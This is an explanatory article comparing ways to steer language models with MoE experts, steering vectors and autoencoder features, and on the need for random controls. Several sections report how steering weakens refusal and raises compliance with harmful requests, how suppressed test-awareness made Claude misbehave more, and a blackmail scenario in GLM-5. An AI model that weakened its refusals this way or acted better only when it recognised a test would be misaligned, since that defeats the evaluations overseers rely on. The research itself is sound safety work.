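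Perhaps the best defence of sparse autoencoders is that they have other uses, even if simpler methods steer better. *Position* (2025) points out that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept, and steering towards a named concept is such a task. It argues that autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected cue that biases a model's output. This fits the evidence, but it is a more modest claim than the one that made feature steering famous.

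### Experts compared with features

Dahlke and colleagues claim that the experts of an MoE model work about as well as autoencoder features for explaining and steering the model, and that they don't require the extensive training that autoencoders do.

The claim about training holds for their own method, which only requires running prompts and counting the router's choices. Some later methods, such as that of te Lintelo and colleagues, fit a table of adjustments with a small extra network, but this still takes little compute. Each Gemma Scope autoencoder was trained on at least 4 billion tokens of text, though less may be enough. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as one trained on 50 million (0.972 against 0.977, where 1 is perfect). However, autoencoders that perform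 alike may not have learned the same features, a caution given in the paper's subtitle.

There is much less evidence for the claim of similar control. The team did not use an autoencoder on R1, and looked for experts behind only two behaviours, refusal and the language the model reasons in. Experts also differ from features in what they add. A feature always adds the same direction, in varying amounts, whereas an expert is a small network that can add quite different vectors for different tokens, and switching it off removes all of them.

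The comparison fits better in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which studies experts so small that each can write along only one direction. The paper compares these experts to the directions in an autoencoder's dictionary. It also suggests that larger experts may mix more meanings, and the experts in models like R1 are far larger.

There are also fewer experts to choose from, with 128 routed experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B compared with at least 32,000 features. Features also come with labels, which have become cheap to produce. The research group EleutherAI estimated that language models could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. AXBENCH shows how reliable such labels are for steering.

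No published experiment appears to compare steering with experts and steering with autoencoder features on the same model and behaviour. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) comes closest. It compares experts with steering vectors and finds that the experts whose use changes most with a behaviour do not reliably indicate which steering directions work. A direct test is now feasible, since several teams have steered the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and anyone can download its autoencoders.

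| | Experts | Steering vectors | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | None if one counts the router's choices; minutes for a small extra network | None for a difference in means; a training run per concept for trained vectors | One autoencoder per layer, on millions to billions of tokens; none if somebody has published it |
| Number of handles | Fixed by the model: 448 in Mixtral 8x22B, 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 14,848 in R1 | One for each behaviour that somebody has examples of | Tens of thousands to millions per layer |
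| Precision | Low: an expert may do several jobs | One direction, which may include accidental differences between the examples | One direction, sometimes very narrow; many features barely affect the output |
| Readable labels | Few; researchers name groups of experts after a behaviour | The behaviour in the examples | Automatic labels for every feature, often poor guides to steering |
| Which models qualify | MoE models with accessible weights | Any model with accessible weights | Any model with accessible weights; in practice, mostly those with published dictionaries |
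| Strength of evidence | Several models and behaviours, some with random controls; no common benchmark | Benchmark of 500 concepts and many separate studies; effects vary between inputs | Same benchmark, almost all on Gemma 2; poor by default, disputed after careful selection |

### Which method to use

Prompting is the only way to steer a model through a chat window or an API. It is usually worth trying first even with access to the weights, because it beat every other method by a wide margin on the larger models in AXBENCH.

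However, users can override a prompt more easily than a trained vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to suppress 20 simple behaviours, each defined by a rule, while the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma-3-27B, a system prompt scored 0.275 out of 2 and a trained vector scored 0.734. In a separate test without such override attempts, prompting suppressed concepts better than the vector (1.258 against 1.031). A vector therefore makes sense for a restriction that users will try to override.

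When the behaviour is known and examples of it are available, the choice of method depends mostly on how much effort one wants to spend. A difference in means is quick to compute and is enough to find out whether a direction exists. With a hundred or so examples, training the vector works much better. If the change can be permanent, one can merge a LoRA into the weights, and the model runs at its normal speed.

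Steering vectors also work in MoE models, so having such a model is not in itself a reason to switch experts. Switching experts is the sensible choice for somebody who wants to know what the router's decisions do. It also suits a model as large as R1 if nobody has trained autoencoders for it and the behaviour shows up clearly in the router's choices. The best practical use so far is shortening reasoning, because expert edits shortened it more than a general instruction to be concise did.

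Sparse autoencoder features are most useful to people who don't yet know which concept they are looking for. *Steering LLMs?* itself describes feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production, and recommends it mainly for research. An auditor who wonders why a model keeps giving strange answers can list the features active on those answers, then steer with a few of them to check which ones affect the answers. Once the auditor knows the concept, they can collect examples of it and train a vector, which would probably control the behaviour better than the feature would.

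## How do targeted interventions compare with random ones?

If an auditor strengthens a suspicious feature and the model's answers change, the feature may not be the reason, because adding a random vector of the same size might have changed them too. Random interventions are therefore a useful comparison, but they aren't the same as leaving the model alone. In some experiments, random vectors made models comply with requests they always refused without steering.

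### Why a random push has an effect

In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any chosen one is zero on average, with a typical magnitude of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so this magnitude is 1/64, or about 0.016. Adding a random vector of length 10 therefore typically changes the activation's projection onto a formality direction by about 0.16, while adding a formality vector of the same length changes it by 10.

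A random vector also weakens the signals already in the residual stream, regardless of this overlap. The model rescales the residual stream before each step, so adding a vector as long as the activation itself reduces every existing signal to about 71% of its original strength. Any random vector of this length does this, so the effect doesn't cancel out across many random vectors.

Adding a vector also gives later layers inputs unlike those they had in training. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering vectors disrupted the normal distribution of activations and harmed fluency and general ability. A random vector may disrupt that distribution more than a steering vector of equal length, because activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, and a random vector is chosen without regard to that pattern.

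Whether the disturbance changes the model's behaviour depends on how close the decision was. Take a model that responds to vague requests with a clarifying question when that option scores higher than answering directly. Call the question's lead $m$, and suppose that random vectors change it by normally distributed amounts with standard deviation $s$. The chance that a random vector reverses the decision is

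$$P = \Phi(-m/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Lead of the question | Chance of reversal, $s = 1$ | Chance of reversal, $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 40% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2% |

Doubling the noise hardly changes the chance of reversing the closest decision, but it makes a reversal seven times as likely when the lead is 2. By contrast, a vector that reliably lowered every lead by 1.5 would always reverse the first two decisions and never the other two.

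Refusal may be a close decision in this sense. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models with vectors made from harmless data for purposes such as controlling the format of answers. These vectors made the usual opening words of refusals less likely, and the models became easier to prompt into giving harmful answers.

### Directed effects and noise

Noise can also reverse decisions in the other direction. If the model was about to answer directly, with a lead of 0.5, a random push might make it ask a question instead. Evaluations should therefore count the changes in each direction, not just the net change. If 12 prompts switch from questions to answers and 10 others switch from answers to questions, the net change is only two, although the edit affected 22 prompts.

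In Jalal-Kamali's experiment with clarifying questions, ablating the question-asking direction in Llama-3.3-70B had a directed effect. The number of test prompts that led to a question fell from 21 to nine. Two prompts started leading to a question, so 14 must have stopped. If each of these 16 changes had been equally likely to go either way, there would be a 0.2% chance of at least 14 prompts stopping. Noise is an even less likely explanation because 29 prompts could have started leading to a question, while only 21 could have stopped.

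The direction of a change doesn't show whether an intervention is targeted when the behaviour is already at its limit. If a model refuses every request in a test, any change must be towards answering, so even pure noise looks like a directed effect. Finding out whether a vector weakens refusal in particular or only makes decisions less reliable also requires testing it on harmless requests that the model normally answers. Comparing the vector with random interventions helps in both tests.

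### What each control rules out

| Random control | What it has in common with the real intervention | What it can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Size of the push | Any push of this size has the effect | Many directions that the model uses have the effect |
| Random autoencoder feature at equal strength | Size of the push, and a direction learned from activations | Most learned directions have the effect | The feature works, but its label is wrong |
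| Random set of equally many experts | Number of experts | Changing any set of this size has the effect | Other experts that run equally often have the effect |
| Vector from shuffled labels | The prompts and the method of calculation | The method finds an effective vector however one divides the prompts | The vector represents something that accompanies the behaviour, such as a topic |

For the last control, suppose a researcher has 50 formal and 50 informal texts. They mix the texts, divide them at random into two groups of 50, and take the difference between the groups' average activations. Each group contains about 25 formal texts, so formality mostly cancels out. This leaves chance variation, with a standard deviation along each direction of $\sqrt{2/50} = 0.2$ times that of a single activation. The resulting vector is usually shorter than the real one, so the researcher has to scale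 it up for a fair comparison. It points mainly along directions in which activations naturally vary, so it is a more demanding control than a direction drawn at random from the whole space. It also takes little extra computation, because the researcher has already recorded the activations.

Targeted and random edits are harder to match in size when the edit isn't an addition. As a control for ablating the question-asking direction, Jalal-Kamali ablated a random direction, which hardly changed the number of questions. But Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries in its residual stream, so a typical random direction accounts for only $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 1.1%, of an activation's length. Removing so little would probably do nothing even if the model's behavior were easy to disturb. A fairer control would ablate a direction along which the activations are about as large as along the question-asking direction.

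Random experts have the same weakness if they run less often than the selected ones, as was probably the case in the DeepSeek-R1 study.

### A thousand random directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) mainly studied random vectors, drawing 1,000 of them. They tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories.

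They added each vector at one layer, to the tokens of both the request and the response. They set the vector's length to $c$ times the average length of activations at that layer. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether the response contained the harmful content requested, and counted nonsense as safe. Of 100 responses that Qwen3-8B had judged harmful, humans judged six to be safe.

The first experiment used a single request and varied the strength $c$ and the layer of the random vectors. Falcon3-7B complied most often at $c = 1$, with 4% of the vectors, and Llama 3 8B at $c = 2$, with 8%. Higher strengths reduced compliance because the text became incoherent. Random vectors had much less effect in late layers than in early or middle ones, which fits the researchers' view that refusal is determined partway through the model.

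The team then ran all 100 requests. The table compares settings from the first version of the paper, in September 2025, with one from the revised version. The fifth column gives the share of the original signal that remains after the model rescales an activation of average length. This share is $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$ when the added vector is at right angles to the activation.

| Version | Model | Layer | $c$ | Original signal left | Average compliance |
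|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Llama 3 8B | One third of the way through | 2.0 | 45% | 17% |
| First | Qwen2.5-7B | One third of the way through | 1.5 | 55% | 10% |
| Revised | Llama 3.1 8B | Halfway through | 0.75 | 80% | 4.6% |

According to the abstract of the first version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to 2–27%. In the version listed for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the range is 1–13%. The most likely reason is that the team steered the models much less strongly. Their revised experiments included steering Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of $c = 0.5$, below the lowest strength in the first version. They also changed the layer and one of the models, so strength may not explain the whole drop.

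Both ranges also make the effect look larger than it was on a typical request. The 27% was Llama 3 8B's rate in the category where it complied most often, and the 13% matches the highest category in the revised results. The averages, 17% and 4.6%, are better summaries. Even 4.6% is a lot for a model that refused all of these requests without steering. The weaker settings are also closer to what people would use in practice.

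### Random vectors compared with autoencoder features

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from an autoencoder that Goodfire published for layer 19. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that features were more harmful than random directions, by 2 to 4 percentage points on the single request. In the revised abstract, they describe the two only as comparable. Both averaged 4.6% on the full set, but they added the random vectors at a slightly earlier layer, where models tend to be easier to disturb. If they had added both at the same layer, the features might have had the larger effect.

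In the revised paper, 353 of the 1,000 features made the model comply with at least five of the 100 requests, as did 387 of the random vectors. These counts mostly restate the average compliance rate, though the team takes such numbers as a sign that the danger is widespread. If every vector had a 4.6% chance of making the model comply with each request, 49% of vectors would reach five by luck alone.

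The most effective feature made the model comply with 35 requests, which would be practically impossible if all features had the same 4.6% chance. Some features therefore weaken refusal much more than others. Their labels did not indicate this effect. In the first version, the most effective feature was labelled "brand identity".

These results also help in judging whether a particular feature controls refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. If strengthening the feature made the model comply with six of the 100 requests, that would be weak evidence, because about a third of the features in the sample did nearly as well or better. Compliance with 50 requests would be much stronger evidence.

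Korznikov and colleagues found that the 30 features most effective at disrupting refusal had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, which is close to what random directions would give. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), by contrast, found that the effect of trait vectors on safety did correlate with their overlap with the refusal direction. These findings could both hold if overlap matters when a vector has enough of it, while vectors with almost none disrupt refusal in some other way.

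The effects also depended heavily on the request. A vector that succeeded on one request was barely more likely to succeed on a request in another category. If each vector weakened refusal by a fixed amount, one that worked on a firmly refused request would work on nearly all the others. The table of leads above is too simple because it treats a push as a change in one number, and how a vector changes that number seems to depend on the text.

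### Why random rotations did so little

Vu and Nguyen got a very different result in October 2025 when, as a control for their rotation method, they replaced the refusal plane with one defined by two random directions. In five of six models, rotating through the full circle had little or no effect on refusal. The sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, changed erratically and often wrote incoherent or irrelevant text.

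The difference in the size of the edits could explain much of this. In a space with $d$ dimensions, an activation's projection onto a random plane has about $\sqrt{2/d}$ of the activation's length. For Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams tested, that is 2.2%. The largest possible rotation, a half-turn, moves the activation by twice this, or 4.4% of its length. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors with 75% of the average activation's length to the same model, which is about 17 times as large a change.

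A rotation also doesn't weaken the signals outside the plane. On the other hand, Vu and Nguyen rotated activations before every attention and feed-forward step, while Korznikov and colleagues edited only one layer. Many small changes might add up, but apparently their combined effect was small in five of the models.

The two teams also measured different things. Vu and Nguyen searched for stock refusal phrases in the responses to 104 requests, at 36 angles. A random rotation that changed 4.6% of those responses would have moved the refusal score by about five requests, which could easily be called a minimal effect. Such a change is much easier to see in an average over 1,000 vectors than in a curve for one plane.

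The results for random planes therefore don't show that models still work after large random changes to their activations. The random planes are also a weak control for Vu and Nguyen's method, because rotating an activation by the same angle in two planes can change it by different amounts. Suppose an activation has length 100, and its projection has length 20 in the refusal plane and 2.2 in the random one. A quarter-turn moves the activation by $20\sqrt{2} \approx 28$ in the refusal plane and by about 3 in the random one. A random plane in which the projection also had length 20 would be a better control.

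Vu and Nguyen also tried planes made from the refusal direction and one random direction. In most models, these planes gave weaker and less smooth control than the original plane. Qwen2.5-7B still responded well, and in Llama-3.2-3B the effect remained clear but occurred at different angles. All of these planes contained the refusal direction, so the second direction evidently matters too.

### What a single random draw can show

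Many studies compare a targeted intervention with only one random direction or one random set of experts. For example, Dahlke and colleagues found that switching off ten selected experts in DeepSeek-R1 turned about 40% of refusals into answers, while switching off one random set of ten turned about 9%.

Chance could affect the difference of 31 percentage points through the choice of prompts and the choice of random experts. The choice of prompts is the smaller problem. If R1 had refused 200 of the questions, the difference would have a standard error of about 4 points, so it would almost certainly not be due to which questions the team asked. The experiment is good evidence that the ten selected experts matter more on such questions than the ten random ones tested.

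Comparing the selected set with a single random set can't show how unusual the selected set is among all possible sets of ten. Even if the selected set had been chosen at random, it would have an even chance of beating a single control. Another random set might have changed 2% of refusals, or 30%, and adding more questions would not show how much random sets vary.

To place the selected set in a distribution, a researcher has to draw many random sets. If $b$ out of $N$ random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the p-value is

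$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}.$$

This is the probability that the selected set would rank at least that high if it were just another random set. The table shows the best possible case, in which no random set does as well as the selected one. The last column, $1 - 0.05^{1/N}$, gives the largest share of all random sets that could still do as well, at 95% confidence.

| Random sets drawn | Smallest possible p-value | Share of random sets that could still match |
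|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 45% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 3% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

So 19 random sets are the minimum for the usual 5% threshold, and 99 would give a reasonable picture of the distribution.

A researcher could use fewer random sets by assuming that their effects follow a normal distribution. If five sets had changed 7%, 8%, 9%, 9% and 12% of refusals, their mean would be 9% and their standard deviation 1.9 points. The selected experts' 40% would be more than 16 standard deviations above the mean, so most people would accept five sets as enough.

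The assumption is risky because a few random interventions may have very large effects. In Korznikov and colleagues' revised results, features made Llama 3.1 8B comply with 4.6% of requests on average, but the best of the 1,000 features reached 35%, almost eight times the average. R1's 40% is between four and five times the figure for its single control. The effects of experts in R1 may vary much less than those of features in Llama, but one random draw can't show whether they do.

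Testing each random set on fewer questions limits the computing needed to test more sets. With 50 refused questions, a rate of 9% has a standard error of 4 points, precise enough to distinguish it from 40%. Testing 99 random sets on 50 questions each takes 4,950 responses, about 6.5 times the original number of questions (756). The random sets should also match the selected set in how often their experts run and which layers those experts are in.

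Repeating a comparison in different settings also helps. In Wang and colleagues' 16 settings, the targeted edits always shortened the output, while the random ones lengthened it in 14. If targeted edits were no better than random ones, they would produce the shorter output in at least 14 of 16 independent comparisons only 0.2% of the time. The settings share models, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

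Researchers often search for the best layer and strength before they report a result, which gives the targeted intervention an advantage. If they try 20 independent settings that have no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will beat 95% of random interventions ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). For a fair comparison, they should put each random vector through the same search, or choose the settings on one set of prompts and test them on another.

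### Dictionaries of random directions

Testing whether an autoencoder's training was useful requires comparing it with an autoencoder that couldn't learn properly, not just choosing random features from the trained one.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with three partly random versions. In each version, the researchers set an important part of the autoencoder to random values and restricted what training could change. One version has a frozen decoder, so every feature keeps the random direction it started with. The researchers used four common tests: how well the autoencoders reconstruct activations, how easily their features can be labelled, how well the features detect concepts, and how well one can edit a model with them.

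A version called "soft-frozen" came surprisingly close to the corresponding trained autoencoders, explaining only 6% less of the variance in activations. It explained about as much as a fully trained autoencoder of the older ReLU type. Its features also scored as well on automatic labelling as those of the trained versions.

This matters for steering because a feature's label depends on the encoder, while steering uses its decoder direction. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can learn to activate a feature on a recognisable kind of text even though training never adjusted the feature's direction.

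In a dictionary of 32,768 random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the direction closest to a given concept has a cosine similarity to it of only about $\sqrt{2\ln(32768)/2048} \approx 0.10$. Steering with that direction would push the model almost entirely in other directions. A feature can therefore have an accurate label and still be a poor steering vector, which fits the weak results of labelled features on AXBENCH.

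The comparison shows that good reconstruction and good labels are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses. Anyone who wants to steer with a dictionary should therefore test whether its features steer better than those of a random dictionary. Trained features can still differ from random ones. Claude's addition feature, for example, made the model treat multiplication as addition, which a random direction would be very unlikely to do.

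### Random controls in developers' safety tests

Random controls also matter when developers use steering to test a new model. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would, so developers try to suppress this recognition and see what changes. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* presents the company's safety evaluations of a model it released in 2025. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers steered the model as part of its pre-release assessment. They used features related to evaluations, and vectors derived from pairs of sentences that presented a scenario as fictional or real. Claude then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and some of the steering also made it misbehave more.

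The obvious explanation is that Claude had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But it might also have been so close to misbehaving that any vector of this strength would have changed its behaviour. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to steer with unrelated vectors of the same strength and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

A replication by the UK AI Security Institute shows why this comparison is necessary. Its researchers tested the approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026, in a scenario where the model could use blackmail. According to gentic.news, vectors made from unrelated text, including one about where to place things on shelves, changed the blackmail rate as much as vectors about evaluations did.

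The outlet rightly concludes from this result that unrelated vectors aren't a neutral baseline, but they can still be a good control. If a vector about shelves has as much effect as one about evaluations, then the change in blackmail isn't evidence that GLM-5 had been behaving well because it recognised the test. The result doesn't show that the same is true of Claude, which may be harder to disturb. For either model, one would need to compare the evaluation vectors with many unrelated ones to judge whether their effect is unusual.

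## What else changes when one behaviour is steered?

Switching off ten experts did little harm to DeepSeek-R1's MT-Bench scores, but that was one edit at one setting. Most steering methods have an adjustable strength, and their side effects usually grow with it. A fair test therefore measures both the intended effect and the side effects at several strengths.

### Reading a trade-off curve

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They found a feature that was active while the model refused one such request, and clamped it to high values. The table gives percentages.

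| Clamp value | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Going from no clamp to a clamp of 10 raised refusals of harmful requests by 32.3 percentage points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 10.2 points, a loss of about 0.3 points of accuracy for each point of refusal gained. Going from 10 to 12 raised refusals by only 5.4 points and lowered accuracy by another 22.6, a loss of over four points for each point gained. MMLU offers four answers per question, so a score of 36% isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing.

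Let $E(\alpha)$ be the gain in the intended behaviour at strength $\alpha$, and $C(\alpha)$ the loss on some other measure. Plotting $C$ against $E$ is most useful, because a strength of 12 may mean different things for two methods, or even for two features. The curve bends back where stronger steering weakens the behaviour, as in Bas and Novak's experiments. There is no reason to use those settings, since weaker steering gives the same gain with a smaller loss.

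O'Brien and colleagues' results for a second refusal feature show that comparing methods at only one strength can mislead. With both features clamped to 12, the model scored 57.5% on MMLU with the second and 36.0% with the first. But with the first feature clamped to 10, the model scored slightly higher on MMLU (58.6%) than with the second at 12, and refused more of the harmful requests (90.7% against 79.1%). The second feature still gave better results on the other two measures, with 19.5% of harmless requests refused and a score of 76.9% on GSM8K. The choice between them depends on which side effect matters more.

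### Why did the test scores fall?

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the drop in accuracy. The model answered wrongly more often, and on MMLU it picked option C far more than any other. Poor reconstruction by the autoencoder doesn't explain the drop either, because they had added the reconstruction error back.

The loss is not limited to safety features. When the team strengthened a feature for Western philosophy instead, accuracy could fall even further, and in one answer the model wrote that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Strengthening refusal in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%. The team offers no mechanism for these losses. One plausible contributor is that a strongly clamped feature takes up part of the rescaled residual stream at every token, even when the text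 is unrelated to it.

The simplest way to reduce side effects is to steer less strongly. Clamping two refusal features to only 4 cut the success rate of one automated attack on Phi-3 Mini from 53.8% to 13.0%, while the model's MMLU score fell 3 points and its GSM8K score rose 2. This attack works largely by suppressing the start of a refusal, so it is probably a favourable case for steering refusal features. Against another attack, clamping one feature to 4 lowered the success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%.

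Another remedy is conditional steering, which switches the intervention on only for inputs that need it. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lee and colleagues, who proposed this after finding that a refusal vector harmed general performance. If steering lowered accuracy by 10 points whenever it was on, and a classifier wrongly switched it on for 3% of ordinary questions, average accuracy across all ordinary questions would fall by 0.3 points. If the classifier caught 90% of the inputs that need steering, steering would lose a tenth of its intended effect. However, steering would still have its full side effects on the inputs where it was on, and a disguised request may get past the classifier as easily as it gets past the model.

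Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, combine such a gate with a more selective edit. They first let the model begin its answer without steering and identify the features that support a harmful continuation. They then generate the answer again with those features set to zero, and raise a separate set of refusal features for the first part of the answer only. They report that, in tests on two small Qwen3.5 base models, this largely preserved general ability and the gate minimised the remaining side effects. The method requires extra computation because every steered prompt needs a trial run.

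They also found that some earlier feature-steering methods had seemed safe only because the model's text had become incoherent. A judge looking for harmful content will pass gibberish, so a safety score is hard to interpret without a measure of coherence.

### Vectors for ordinary traits

Steering can also unintentionally change whether a model refuses a request. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Findings of the ACL, July 2026) audits vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. The researchers made the vectors with Panickssery and colleagues' method and tested them on six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They counted how often each model complied with 100 harmful requests, first as plain text and then inside two standard kinds of adversarial prompt.

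The largest increase in compliance was 57 percentage points and the largest decrease was 50. Averaged over all traits and strengths, compliance rose or fell by 1.5 to 4.2 points on plain requests, depending on the model. On adversarial prompts, the average change ranged from 1.4 points in the smallest Qwen model to 20.6 in the 14-billion-parameter one. A developer who tested a steered model only on plain requests could easily conclude that the vector was harmless.

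A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how its vector affected compliance. The sycophancy vector made models comply more, which makes some sense, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them comply less. A better predictor was the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction, computed as Arditi and colleagues had done. For one kind of adversarial prompt, this similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

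Based on the fitted lines, each unit of strength in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would raise compliance about 19 points more for a vector with a similarity of −0.1 to refusal than for one at right angles to it. In Llama 2 7B, the difference is under 4 points. The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, but one unit of strength may also be a bigger push in a larger model, because the vectors inherit the scale of the activations they come from.

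A vector's overlap with refusal also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. Qwen models wrongly refused fewer of these requests when steered with the self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, and many more when steered with a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards it.

### Removing the overlap

If overlap with the refusal direction $r$ causes the problem, one can subtract it from the steering vector before using it:

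$$v' = v - (r \cdot v)\, r.$$

This is directional ablation applied to the vector instead of the activations. In the audit, it shrank the average change in compliance by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. That is surprisingly little, given that similarity to $r$ had explained nearly all the variation between vectors. The researchers suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may write the removed part back. Both explanations would fit the correlation if vectors that oppose $r$ also tend to oppose the other refusal directions. Similarity to $r$ would then be a good predictor of the change in compliance but only part of its cause.

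In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) therefore search for the direction to remove instead of assuming it. They favour a direction whose removal keeps the model refusing harmful requests, but the steered behaviour must stay close to the original and refusals of harmless requests must not rise. The table gives average compliance with harmful requests, in percent, across three traits and seven test conditions.

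| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The repaired vectors had about 105%, 88% and 113% of the original effect on the trait, in the order of the table. Wrong refusals hardly changed on ordinary instructions and rose by up to about 4 points on borderline ones. Both limits were necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped them for one trait in Llama, wrong refusals rose by 50 points, because the easiest way to stop a model from complying with harmful requests is to make it refuse nearly everything.

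They conclude that the safety cost is a separable part of the vector, but the results suggest something slightly different. If the repair had only removed a harmful part, compliance should have returned to the unsteered rate. In Qwen2.5-7B it fell well below that rate in most conditions, whether they added the repaired vector or subtracted it. Their search rewards extra refusals, so it may have found vectors that interfere with the adversarial prompts through a different mechanism. A developer would welcome the lower compliance, but it is weaker evidence about the original vector's components.

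### A vector from a badly trained model

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can cause the same effect. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same programming requests, and averaged the difference between their activations to get a vector, which they added to the original model.

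The table shows the percentage of 313 harmful requests that each version answered both harmfully and coherently. None of the requests came from the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
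| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

On a second benchmark, the steered models gave such answers to 15–62% of requests, compared with at most 4.3% for the original models. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also raised the rate in Qwen3.5-27B. With a vector from a model trained on *secure* code, the rate stayed at zero on both benchmarks and nearly all answers were still coherent. This control matters because even random vectors can weaken refusals. However, the team did not equalise the vectors' lengths, so the secure-code vector may have changed the model's activations less than the others did.

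Cao and colleagues also conclude that steering is generally worse than fine-tuning, but this is harder to accept because they added three times the average difference between the two models. At the layers they edited, the steering was therefore three times as strong as the fine-tuning they compared it with. For Qwen3.5-27B, the gap in the table is also only 3.5 points, and what appears to be the same steering setting gave 33.5% instead of 23.3% in another of their experiments.

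The word "misalignment" is also too broad for what the benchmarks measure. Both consist of harmful requests, so the results show that the vectors weakened refusal across many subjects. Cao and colleagues note that earlier work distinguishes emergent misalignment from ordinary compliance, because a misaligned model may refuse a direct request yet give disturbing answers to open-ended questions. They did not test steered models on such questions.

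Their experiment on strength, which edited a different set of layers in Qwen3.5-27B, again shows why the measurement should include coherence. The rate of coherent harmful answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, rose to 37.4% at 2.5, and fell to zero at 5. Average coherence was 94 out of 100 at a strength of 1 but only 4 at a strength of 5, where the model wrote almost nothing intelligible, so the drop to zero was not a return to safe behaviour.

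### When the router reads the vector

In an MoE model, an added vector has a side effect that dense models don't have, because it also changes the router's scores. With router matrix $W$, activation $h$ and steering vector $v$, the scores become

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv.$$

The vector shifts each expert's score by a fixed amount at that layer, and on some tokens this is enough to change which experts run.

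Adding a steering vector can unintentionally change which expert runs. Suppose a layer has two experts and runs only the one with the higher score. The first expert's score is the first entry of the activation, and the second expert's score is the second entry. On the activation (2.0, 1.8, 1.0), the router selects the first expert. Adding a formality vector of (−0.2, 0.3, 1.5) changes the scores to 1.8 and 2.1, so the second expert runs instead.

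Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, tested four existing steering methods on Mixtral and found an average success rate of 9.5%. The rate rose to 51.8% when they steered in the same way but made the router keep the choices it would have made without steering.

Their method removes from the vector everything the router can detect. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $W$, the edited vector is

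$$v' = v - QQ^{\top}v, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wv' = 0.$$

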